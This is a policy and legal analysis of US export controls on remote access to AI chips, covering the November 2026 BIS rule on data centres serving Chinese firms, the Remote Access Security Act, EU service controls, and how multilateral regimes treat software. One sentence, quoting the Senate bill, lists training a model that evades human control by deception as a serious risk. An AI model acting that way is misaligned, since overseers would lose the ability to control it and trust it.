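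Developers' reactions to the new rule are further evidence that they relied on foreign chips. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week the US government announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, as *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported. By early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business.

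The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects longer gaps between its major releases if it loses access to chips abroad. That is plausible for a developer that trains on rented Blackwell chips, since the best Chinese alternatives are much slower. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two, from Huawei and Cambricon, at 55 to 75 per cent below that of the H100, which is itself much slower than Blackwell.

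Moonshot could shorten those gaps by buying H200s under licence, if both governments allow it, or by making better use of the chips it has. Larger firms may change which work they do abroad. w.media described firms training models abroad on Nvidia chips and then running them in China on domestic ones, but SemiAnalysis now expects Chinese developers to train at home and serve users from overseas data centres.

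## The November 2026 US rule on data centres serving Chinese companies

The rule that led Moonshot to abandon its Indonesian deal took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applied at once, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS had already taken three smaller steps, but they did not restrict most commercial rental of computing power.

### Three earlier steps

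In May 2025 BIS warned that Chinese companies might use advanced chips for military and intelligence work. US rules already required a licence to train AI for some such purposes, according to *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026). But a developer training a general-purpose chatbot has no military purpose to declare, even if an army later uses the chatbot, so most rentals fell outside the requirement.

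The H200 licence conditions of January 2026 required a list of remote users and checks on customers, and they restricted transfers of model weights. But they covered chips going to China, while the rental business was outside China. The text in the Federal Register (2026) also kept the presumption of denial for H200-class chips that reach China from a third country.

Under these conditions, a company in Beijing had some chance in the spring of 2026 of getting a licence to install H200s at home, but could expect a refusal if it wanted to install them in Malaysia. Yet it could rent much faster chips in Malaysia from an independent operator, generally without a licence.

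The third step, the guidance of 31 May 2026, concerned foreign subsidiaries. The law firm Hogan Lovells traces the headquarters test to November 2023, when BIS included it in an end-use control. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, moved the test to a different part of the regulations. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. The guidance confirmed that it did, because the test was older than the Diffusion Rule.

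Some data centres may already have received chips without the necessary licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told "bona fide operators" that they need not stop using such chips "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, noted that the guidance does not define a bona fide operator or give a timeline. Permission to keep using the chips also does not make the original sales lawful.

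*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August BIS was studying how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. BIS's interest followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In Stan's article *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A few days earlier, according to 황, Axios had reported that the Commerce Secretary was holding up measures against chip smuggling that the President had ordered. Whatever the reason, BIS now has to interpret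 and enforce a rule it did not write.

### How § 744.24 works

The new § 744.24 of the EAR requires anyone exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced computing items to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the items to supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The licence is for the chips, so BIS has not declared computing power itself to be an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the position BIS took in its letters of 2009 and 2014 but does not entirely overturn it.

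The control covers the advanced chips on the US list, the computers and servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which BIS lists separately, according to Morrison Foerster.

The test is what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. The EAR's broad definition of knowledge applies here too, so ignoring obvious signs does not protect the seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

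A seller that makes honest enquiries and finds nothing suspicious does not need a licence under this section. That protects careful exporters, but it also gives customers a reason to hide who they are. Some suppliers seem to have decided the risk is not worth taking. In *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), SemiAnalysis describes the supply chain and capital markets as curbing anything related to China, which is more than the rule requires.

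Section 744.24 uses the same headquarters test as the May 2026 guidance, regardless of where the data centre is. A minority Chinese stake does not bring a company under the test, though the supplier's enquiries should reveal it. Companies that have moved their headquarters out of China and spin-offs such as Megaspeed are harder to classify, because their status may depend on ownership records that a supplier cannot easily check.

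**Amount.** The data centre must provide more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, which is the total TPP of all the relevant chips. This total includes chips at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data.

It is less clear whether all of a data centre's Chinese customers count together. In its preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to access for "an entity". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 200 H100s in the same data centre. A cautious operator would add up their chips, which together are well over the limit, even though no firm exceeds it alone.

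The control also applies to chips that are already abroad when a Chinese customer rents them. If the independent operator in Osaka bought its servers for Japanese customers and later rents enough of them to a developer in Beijing, the change of use requires a licence. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or another party, must obtain the licence, even if they had no role in the original purchase. This answers the question that the 2009 and 2014 letters left open, at least for rentals above the threshold.

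**Foreign-made servers.** Under the *de minimis* allowance, a foreign product is normally exempt from the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually no more than a quarter. Section 744.24 removes this allowance where someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use, so building American chips into a foreign server does not free them from the control. Many of the chips are also made abroad. The United States claims authority over those through its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with US technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has kept the worldwide version of that rule for advanced computing items.

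The rule does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption should help companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on recommendations. It will be hard to police, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day.

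BIS will consider each licence application case by case. In its press release, BIS says it aims to bring the rules for remote access closer to those for shipments, but they still differ. An independent operator that wants to rent H200s in Malaysia to a Chinese company is more likely to get a licence than the company would be if it wanted to buy them for a site there. That difference makes much more sense if BIS requires the operator to supervise its customer, as Egan and Heim proposed.

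**Existing services.** A data centre that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it doesn't have the licence by then, even if it has applied, it risks losing its supply of new chips. The rule also gives some shipments already in transit a separate 30-day grace period.

### What the threshold allows

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 chips, or 95 servers of eight:

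12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

To see what a developer could do with them, take a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Each H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its theoretical peak. At 40 per cent utilisation, a reasonable figure for a large training run, the calculation is:

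760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 385 days

A developer that stays just below the limit therefore needs over a year to train one such model, and longer if it also runs experiments. With 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, the same chips could finish in a little over six months.

The GB300, with a TPP of 60,000, reaches the threshold at 200 chips, fewer than three full racks hold. But this TPP is based on the chip's 4-bit speed. At 8 or 16 bits it would be only 40,000, so the threshold allows less 8- or 16-bit work on the newer chip.

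| | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,800 | 60,000 |
| Chips at the threshold | about 760 | 200 |
| Days for 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits | 385 | 580 |
| Days at 8 bits | 190 | 290 |
| Days at 4 bits | no 4-bit mode | 95 |

All these figures assume 40 per cent utilisation, which is harder to achieve with shorter numbers. They also leave out memory and the connections between chips, both of which favour the GB300. Still, a customer that wants to avoid the licence requirement would get more arithmetic from H100s if it trains at 8 or 16 bits, but would do much better with GB300s if it can train at 4 bits.

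The limit is low compared with the deals that prompted the rule. If the roughly 2,400 chips that the four Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia were H100s, they amounted to about 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit. ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips would be about a hundred times the limit.

The larger weakness is that the threshold, like TPP, does not account for how long the chips are used. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold, but one who rents 700 for two years does not, even though the second performs about fifty times as much computation at the same utilisation. A limit on chip-hours would have been more sensible in this respect, although a seller can estimate how many chips a customer will use more easily than how long the customer will use them.

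### Hard cases

Suppose a Beijing developer rents 500 H100s at each of three data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Each site supplies 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but the total is 23.7 million. If one operator runs all three as a single cloud and moves work between them, the sites are probably linked and need a licence. If three unrelated operators run them separately, the text gives little reason to add their computing power together.

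The rule is less clear if the developer itself connects the machines and trains one model across the three sites. The control may apply, because the definition of linked data centres includes digital links. But each operator sees only its own 500 chips, and if it doesn't know about the others, it has probably done nothing wrong. The EAR also forbid transactions meant to evade them, which could cover an operator that split a contract to avoid the control.

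Splitting work this way is easiest for tasks that need little communication between chips, such as answering users' questions or running many small experiments. Training one large model across distant sites is possible, but the chips must exchange a lot of data, and slow connections slow the chips down. Small unlinked sites are also a poor substitute for the existing trade, because ChinaTalk's central estimate of remote access, about a million H100-equivalents, would fill about 1,350 data centres up to the limit.

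A reseller in Singapore might rent 1,000 H100s from a data centre and pass the access on to a developer in Beijing. The data centre cannot avoid the licence simply because its contract is with a Singaporean company. The control covers indirect access, and *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) confirms that this includes computing power received through a third party.

But the operator must know, or have good reason to suspect, who the final customer is. If the reseller lies convincingly, the operator has a defence. The reseller might then be liable as a party making the transfer, although it never possessed a chip. Several resellers with 300 chips each would make the job harder still, since the operator would have to find out who was behind each one before it could calculate the total.

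If Nvidia sells 10,000 GB300s to a data centre in Oregon and a Beijing company rents them all, § 744.24 probably does not apply, even though that is 50 times the threshold. A sale within the United States is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. The preamble says that the control covers data centres "wherever located", but the rule requires a licence only for those three kinds of movement.

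American data centres can therefore keep renting to Chinese companies under the reasoning of the 2009 letter, unless they know that the work will support weapons or military intelligence. This is the clearest gap in the rule, and it follows from BIS's decision to control the movement of chips but not the rental of computing power. The decision makes some sense because US authorities can demand records much more easily from a provider in Oregon than from one in Johor, but a developer in Beijing gets the same finished weights from either.

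### The licence requirement for five countries

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not Chinese customers are involved. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. According to 황, the list that The Information reported on 11 November also included Norway and South Africa, which are not in the final rule.

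Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there needs one even if it has no Chinese customers.

The exemption does not apply to § 744.24. If the American company in Johor rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese firms, it needs a licence for that use like any other operator. The two requirements overlap for the Malaysian competitor. BIS can examine the competitor's customers before the chips arrive, and the competitor has to return to BIS if those customers change.

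The requirement makes up for some weaknesses in the knowledge test. Under § 744.24 alone, a seller that suspects nothing never has to approach BIS, so a well-hidden Chinese customer may escape notice. In the five countries, BIS sees nearly every sale to a non-American company, either through an application or because someone has broken the law. The requirement also burdens many buyers with no connection to China. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, expects the changes to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres across Southeast Asia, according to 박.

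A country-based list also gives companies a reason to move. A Chinese developer's provider could build in an unlisted country, where only the end-use control would apply. BIS can respond by adding that country to the list, and it has threatened to penalise states that tolerate evasion.

The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

### Disputes over earlier deployments

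In the preamble to § 744.24, BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The preamble also contains the statements about earlier data-centre projects that Morrison Foerster considers contestable. Those statements give an operator that believed it was renting lawfully in 2025 reason to worry.

How much the November rule changed depends on how far the older headquarters test reached. That test required a licence for chips "for" companies with headquarters in China, which can cover more than chips delivered to those companies. Under the plan for Malaysia, the cloud company Aolani would buy and operate 36,000 chips for ByteDance. On a broad reading, those chips are for a Chinese company, and their seller needed a licence even before November. On a narrow reading, they are for Aolani, which receives and keeps them, while ByteDance gets only a service.

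The narrow reading has better support where many customers share a data centre, because it fits the 2009 letter. The new threshold also supports this reading. BIS would have had little reason to write a new requirement that begins only at 12 million TPP if every chip bought to serve a Chinese tenant already needed a licence.

The broad reading is more plausible when an operator buys chips for a single Chinese customer that has chosen the equipment and committed to renting all of it. None of the letters addressed such an arrangement, and BIS could argue that the operator was a buyer in name only.

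The uncertainty makes the 90-day period awkward for operators. To get a licence, a data centre must tell BIS about services it already provides to Chinese companies. If BIS takes the broad reading, the application could become evidence that the chips arrived unlawfully. An operator that does not apply avoids that risk for now, but it may lose its supply of new chips after 17 February.

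## Controlling the service: remote access bills, technical assistance and brokering

Section 744.24 and the older headquarters test both control chips, so a seller must work out who the chips are for. A government could instead regulate the service, requiring a provider to get a licence before giving a customer access to chips, whoever bought them and wherever they are. The House of Representatives first passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, in September 2024. Europe and the United States have also controlled some services for decades, mostly to keep skilled help away from foreign weapons programmes.

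### The House and Senate bills

Both versions of the bill would add remote access to the three movements that ECRA already covers. BIS could then require licences for access and penalise violations, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (Wise, 2026). Representative Mike Lawler of New York sponsored the House version, H.R. 2683, which the Congressional Record prints in full. Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced the much narrower Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025.

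| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies based there or with an ultimate parent there, and persons under those governments' jurisdiction |
| Services | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
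| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and away from the item |
| Risk finding | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| State of mind | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent access | None stated |
| Duration | No limit | Ten years |

The difference in which items are covered hardly matters for advanced AI chips, which are on the list, but it does matter for software, because US jurisdiction extends to many ordinary commercial programs that are not. In principle, the House version would let BIS require a license for a French company's use of an office program hosted in Virginia, if the Commerce Secretary found that this use could pose a serious risk.

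The House version is also broader than some of its supporters described. During the January debate, Representative Baumgartner told colleagues that it covered foreign persons of concern from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That limit appears only in the Senate version, but the last category of user there is vague, since a Chinese citizen working for a French university might count as a person subject to the jurisdiction of the Chinese government.

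For services, the Senate version uses a definition of IaaS from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, under which customers can run software of their choice, including operating systems. The Senate version therefore doesn't cover a customer querying a chatbot, but the House version does. A provider might also avoid the Senate version by offering a managed training service, in which it controls the operating system and the customer supplies only data and a program, even though the chips would do the same work.

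Neither version clearly covers a customer who travels to the machines. The four Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur could argue that their access was not *remote* if they worked inside the data centre. If they logged in from a hotel, their access might count as remote, depending on whether an item's "location" means its building, its city or its country.

The risk finding is part of the definition of remote access, so renting computing power would stay lawful after either version passed, until the Commerce Secretary made a finding and BIS wrote a rule. The House wording, "could pose", allows a finding based on what a chip might do. The Senate's "has demonstrated" seems to require evidence of something that has already happened, which would be hard to produce before a developer's first large training run.

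The Senate version's examples of serious risk include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to obtain, automates cyberattacks or evades human control by deception. They also include access to tools made for offensive hacking, and surveillance designed to undermine human rights. These are only examples, so the Secretary could identify other risks. It is less clear whether one finding could cover every advanced chip or whether BIS would need evidence about each customer. Both versions refer to the use of "the item", which supports a finding about a type of chip. That reading would make the Senate version far more useful to BIS.

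The House version applies its list of mental states to the foreign user's access, which is odd because a customer who pays for computing power nearly always means to use it. The provider is the party likely to be mistaken, since it may not know who the customer is. Under ECRA, BIS can generally impose civil penalties without proving that a violator knew about the violation, while a criminal conviction requires wilfulness, a standard the House version expressly leaves unchanged. A provider deceived by a reseller could therefore face a civil penalty under either version, unless BIS wrote a knowledge test into the regulations.

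The Senate's ten-year limit applies only to controls on remote access, not to the rest of ECRA. The Senate version requires a public report within a year on how to protect privacy, reduce compliance costs, speed up licensing and cooperate with other countries. The House version requires BIS to keep two congressional committees informed but states that BIS does not need their approval.

Despite these differences, both versions would cover the gap that § 744.24 leaves in Oregon. A chip in an American data centre is under US jurisdiction even though it has not been exported, so BIS could require a licence before a company in Beijing rented it. Both versions could also apply to foreign providers, since the chip would remain under US jurisdiction abroad.

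### Progress in Congress

The Senate did not act on the 2024 bill, so Lawler introduced a new one in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, as Wise reported. It still needed the Senate's approval and the President's signature.

Lawler has also tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His first attempt, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36* (2024), defined remote access to include any other form of access that the Commerce Secretary might specify by regulation. The later House version drops this power. He tried again with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

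In June 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) publicised a coalition letter asking Congress to include the bill in that year's defence package. The letter said the bill would require American providers to run know-your-customer checks. Neither version of the bill requires these checks, although BIS might do so if it gained power over remote access.

The same month, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a weaker alternative, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This would help providers that already want to report, but a provider that profits from a suspicious customer could stay silent.

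The defence bill negotiations concentrated on other chip measures. A press report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026) listed three for the Senate's package in July. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern, the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track chips abroad. The report did not mention the Remote Access Security Act.

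On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee is responsible for McCormick's bill. Faisal wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the three acts. Faisal added that the AI Overwatch Act also targets Chinese firms' remote access to chips in overseas data centres, using language that McCormick supports.

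That language may or may not be McCormick's bill. A summary of the AI Overwatch Act from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes a more modest measure, which would require the Commerce Department to certify, before approving exports of less advanced chips, that they would not facilitate remote access by unauthorised parties. This would place a condition on chip exports without regulating access itself. In early December, the final text of the defence package was still unpublished, and it was uncertain which approach Congress would adopt.

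### Whether BIS already had the power

Supporters of the bill generally argue that BIS needs new authority. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) repeats Senator Dave McCormick's claim that BIS currently has no authority over remote access. But the announcement from McCormick's office also makes a weaker claim, that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. Representative Amo of Rhode Island used similar words in the House. A law can give an agency power over something it does not mention, so the weaker claim leaves open whether BIS already has this authority.

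The best evidence for McCormick's view is the structure of ECRA. One clause covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. Another covers activities of US persons, but only those connected with listed subjects such as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military and intelligence services. Congress would have had little reason to list those subjects if BIS could already regulate any service involving a controlled item.

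The opposing argument relies on BIS's power over in-country transfers. If a new end use alone counts as a transfer, BIS can require a licence when an operator in Malaysia switches its chips from serving local customers to serving a developer in Beijing. ECRA also lets BIS take other actions necessary to carry out the law, which may help it enforce its power over transfers but is a weak basis for a new power over services.

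This argument works only for chips abroad, so it does not cover a rental in Oregon. It is also weaker for a data centre that has served Chinese customers since it opened, because its end use has not changed. BIS could have controlled the original shipment, but that is a different power from controlling access.

The government's behaviour suggests that it had doubts. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers, relying on the President's emergency economic powers rather than ECRA. In November 2026 BIS again did not require licences for access and applied its new requirement to chips instead. These choices don't prove that BIS lacked the power, since an agency may also prefer a method less likely to end in court.

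BIS probably had some power over large rentals abroad but no general power over remote access. The courts may not settle the question soon, because ECRA exempts BIS's rules from most of the review that agency rules normally receive. The most likely test is a case in which BIS penalises an operator and the operator disputes the charge.

Passing the bill would settle the question for the future but might complicate older cases. FDD Action says the bill would make "clear" that export controls cover cloud computing, which suggests that it only clarifies existing law, but neither version contains a statement saying so. An operator accused over a rental from 2025 could argue that Congress had to create the power because BIS lacked it.

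### Four existing controls on services

The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, covers technical assistance and brokering. Under § 744.6 of the EAR, BIS restricts the support that Americans can give to certain foreign programmes. The State Department controls defence services under separate arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

| Control | Who is regulated | Trigger | Link to a listed item | Knowledge |
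|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical assistance | Anyone providing it from the EU, and EU residents and companies providing it abroad | A technical service connected with an item intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | The item must be on the EU list, unless a member state extends the control | A provider that is aware of the use must notify its government, and one that its government has informed needs a licence |
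| EU brokering | Anyone providing it from the EU | Arranging the supply of an item between two non-EU countries, or trading in it, for the same uses | Same as above | Same as above |
| US-person support | US citizens, permanent residents and companies anywhere, and anyone in the United States | Support for weapons of mass destruction, missiles or foreign military intelligence, with limits by country | None for most services | Knowing that a service may assist the programme, or notice from BIS |
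| US defence services | Mainly US persons | Helping a foreign person design, make, maintain or use a military item, or training foreign forces | The item must be on the US Munitions List, except for military training | None for civil penalties, wilfulness for crimes |

Suppose a company in Amsterdam owns 2,000 GB300 chips in Johor, Malaysia, and rents them to a developer in Beijing that is training a shopping assistant. Engineers in Amsterdam keep the cluster running and answer the customer's questions. The rental is ten times the threshold in § 744.24, so using the chips requires a US licence. None of the four service controls adds a licence requirement.

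**Technical assistance.** The Dutch company clearly falls under the EU regulation, which applies to its staff whether they work in Amsterdam or Johor. It is less clear that renting out a computer is technical assistance. The definition mentions repairs, development, manufacture, testing, maintenance and "any other technical service", and gives instruction, advice and training as forms it may take. Most of these involve a person using a skill. The engineers' advice to the developer fits this definition well, but an automated rental with no human help qualifies only if it counts as "any other technical service".

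The chips must also be on the EU list, which includes some advanced computing chips. Even then, the control applies only to weapons or military purposes, which do not include running a shopping assistant. The Dutch government could not impose a licence requirement by notifying the company, because the notice must concern a use named in the regulation.

The control might also fail if the developer worked for the Chinese army. For countries under an arms embargo, the regulation covers building an item into military equipment, or using certain tools to develop, produce or maintain such equipment. An army that trains a language model to plan its logistics may be doing neither. It is also unclear whether China counts as a country under an arms embargo, because the EU's embargo on China comes from a political declaration of 1989, while the regulation defines an arms embargo by reference to more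 formal decisions of the EU Council, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the United Nations.

The cluster's location could matter too. The regulation exempts technical assistance provided within Japan, the United States and several other partner countries. If the Dutch company kept its chips in Osaka, it could argue that it was providing its service in Japan, even to a customer in Beijing. The exemption makes much more sense for an engineer repairing a machine for a Japanese factory than for computing power, whose user may be in another country.

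**Brokering.** A broker arranges trade between countries outside the EU, or buys and sells items already outside it. The Dutch company may have acted as a broker when it bought its chips in Taiwan and had them sent to Malaysia. It would have had to notify its government if it had known the chips were for a weapons programme.

The later rental is different because the chips stay in Johor. The regulation describes brokering as supply from one non-EU country to another, so an item has to move. An agent in Amsterdam who introduced the developer to a Malaysian data centre for a commission would therefore probably be outside the control, even if the agent knew that the customer designed missiles. The agent's services might still count as technical assistance, but only if they included technical help.

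**Support by US persons.** Section 744.6 is the closest of the four to a true control on services. It covers "any contract, service, or employment" that a US person knows may assist a listed programme, even if no controlled item is involved, so it can apply whether or not computing power is an export. In 2009, BIS told a cloud provider that the restriction could apply to computing services. In May 2025, it warned that US persons may need a licence to support AI training for Chinese companies if they know the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

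The Dutch company is not a US person, but some of its staff may be. If the developer worked for Chinese military intelligence and an American engineer in Amsterdam knew it, the engineer would need a US licence to help. The company could avoid the licence requirement by giving the work to a Dutch colleague. This provision would not require the American to get a licence to help an ordinary commercial customer.

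**Defence services.** US arms rules depend more on what the item is and less on how it will be used. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a commercial satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral helped review the failure, and the State Department alleged that by doing so it had provided China with an unlicensed defence service. Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002. The satellite was civilian, but rockets are on the Munitions List, so help with one could still need approval.

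AI chips are not on that list, so maintaining them for a Chinese customer is not a defence service. The work might count as one if an American provider also helped the customer use its model to design a missile. Renting out the chips alone would be harder to classify that way, because the rules require assistance with the military item itself.

### Commercial end uses

The EU controls and § 744.6 mostly depend on what the customer will do. That is a reasonable test for a specialist hired to repair a missile guidance system, because the purpose is usually clear from the job. But a provider that rents out general-purpose chips may learn only that the customer is training a model. The customer may not know every future use either, since an army can later use a model that was trained for a shop.

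BIS has already extended the US-person control to commercial activity. In October 2022 it told US persons they needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China, even when the equipment they supplied or serviced was outside US jurisdiction. BIS reasoned that such support could contribute to weapons programmes, although the factories also made chips for civilian buyers. ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, responded by telling its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

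BIS could try the same approach with computing power by telling US persons that they need a licence to provide large training clusters to Chinese developers. This would cover American companies' rentals in Oregon without new legislation. Critics could object that most of these developers have no known connection with weapons. The Dutch company could also continue if it kept its American staff away from the work.

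The EU's sanctions on Russia use another method, prohibiting technical assistance and brokering connected with listed dual-use goods for Russian customers, even for civilian purposes. Since October 2025 they have also restricted AI and high-performance computing services. The EU can therefore regulate computing as a service through sanctions, but these need the support of all 27 member governments, and the EU has adopted no comparable restrictions on China.

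The Remote Access Security Act would also reach the Dutch company, on paper. Its chips are under US jurisdiction, its customer is in Beijing, and it rents out raw computing power, so it meets those parts of both definitions, and only the risk finding remains. Under the House version, the Commerce Secretary could decide that Chinese access to clusters of this size could pose a serious risk, whatever the customer was training. Under the Senate version, BIS might have to show that a shopping assistant poses a risk similar to that of a cyberweapon. If Congress wants to control commercial training, the House wording on risk is much more suitable, but the Senate's narrower list of users would spare customers unrelated to the concern.

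## How Wassenaar, the NSG and the MTCR control software and knowledge

Existing controls on services mostly don't cover commercial computing, but the supplier clubs have long controlled software and knowledge, which can also cross a border without a shipment. Wassenaar's dual-use list, the NSG's dual-use list and the MTCR's annex all sort their entries into the same five groups: equipment, the machines that test and produce it, materials, software, and technology. When the NSG lists a machine tool, for example, it also lists certain programs for the tool and the knowledge needed to build or use it. The software and technology entries are the clubs' closest precedent for controlling model weights.

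### How the lists define technology and software

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines technology much as US law does, as information needed for a product's development, production or use. This can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, tables and manuals, or technical assistance, such as instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. EU law also controls technical assistance as a separate service, while the multilateral regimes treat it as a form of technology.

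"Development" covers every stage before serial production, from design research to testing prototypes. "Production" runs from manufacture to quality assurance. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS takes the "and" in that definition literally, so in most cases information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities, and a guide that only explains how to operate a machine does not.

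Wassenaar controls technology only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that put the item on the list. For example, the list includes radio equipment that encodes speech at less than 700 bits per second. A compression method that brings the rate below 700 is required technology, but instructions for moulding the radio's case are not, because they would be the same for a radio that needed 2,000 bits per second. The compression method stays controlled even if an engineer uses it in a product that is not on the list.

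The NSG and the MTCR instead control technology "directly associated" with a listed item. Both use the word "required" in their definitions of technology without explaining it, so governments have more room to include ordinary information about a sensitive machine. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) call for members to control this technology as strictly as the item itself, as far as national law allows.

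All three regimes define software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, either directly or after conversion.

| | Wassenaar dual-use list | NSG dual-use list | MTCR annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | "Required" for a listed item | "Directly associated" with a listed item | "Directly associated" with a listed item |
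| Meaning of "required" | Peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance | Not defined | Not defined |
| Examples of technical data | Models, formulae, tables | Models, formulae | Models, formulae, tables, algorithms |
| Public-domain technology and software | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Basic scientific research | Excluded from technology controls | Excluded from technology controls | Excluded from technology controls |
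| Mass-market software | Excluded, with a stricter test for encryption | Excluded | Excluded if general-purpose |
| Software that may accompany a licensed item | The minimum needed to run and maintain it, without source code | Same, plus bug fixes | Same, plus bug fixes |

The regimes often revise individual entries but rarely change these general rules. Wassenaar's technology rule had the same core wording in 2014 as it does now. The EU's 2025 update, which incorporated Wassenaar's December 2024 list, made no changes to the general notes, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

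### What the exclusions release

Technology or software is in the public domain if someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as such a restriction, so a textbook qualifies even though readers may not reprint it.

The exclusion for basic scientific research is narrower than it sounds. It covers only work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not directed primarily at a practical aim. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send an American journal his paper on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The pathogen was on the EU's control list, and EU law excludes basic research in the same words as the clubs. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence. When his employer challenged the requirement, a Dutch court held in 2013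 that the work had a practical aim and was not basic research. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exclusion applied.

The case also exposed a problem with the public-domain exclusion. A paper is exempt from control once published, but its contents may be controlled until then, so the author may need a licence to publish it. American rules generally do not restrict publication itself.

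Mass-market software is exempt from control if shops or websites sell it without restriction and the buyer can install it without much help from the supplier. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) also requires the program to be general-purpose. Governments could hardly license every sale of such a program, and any foreign buyer could get a copy anyway.

### Model weights under the same wording

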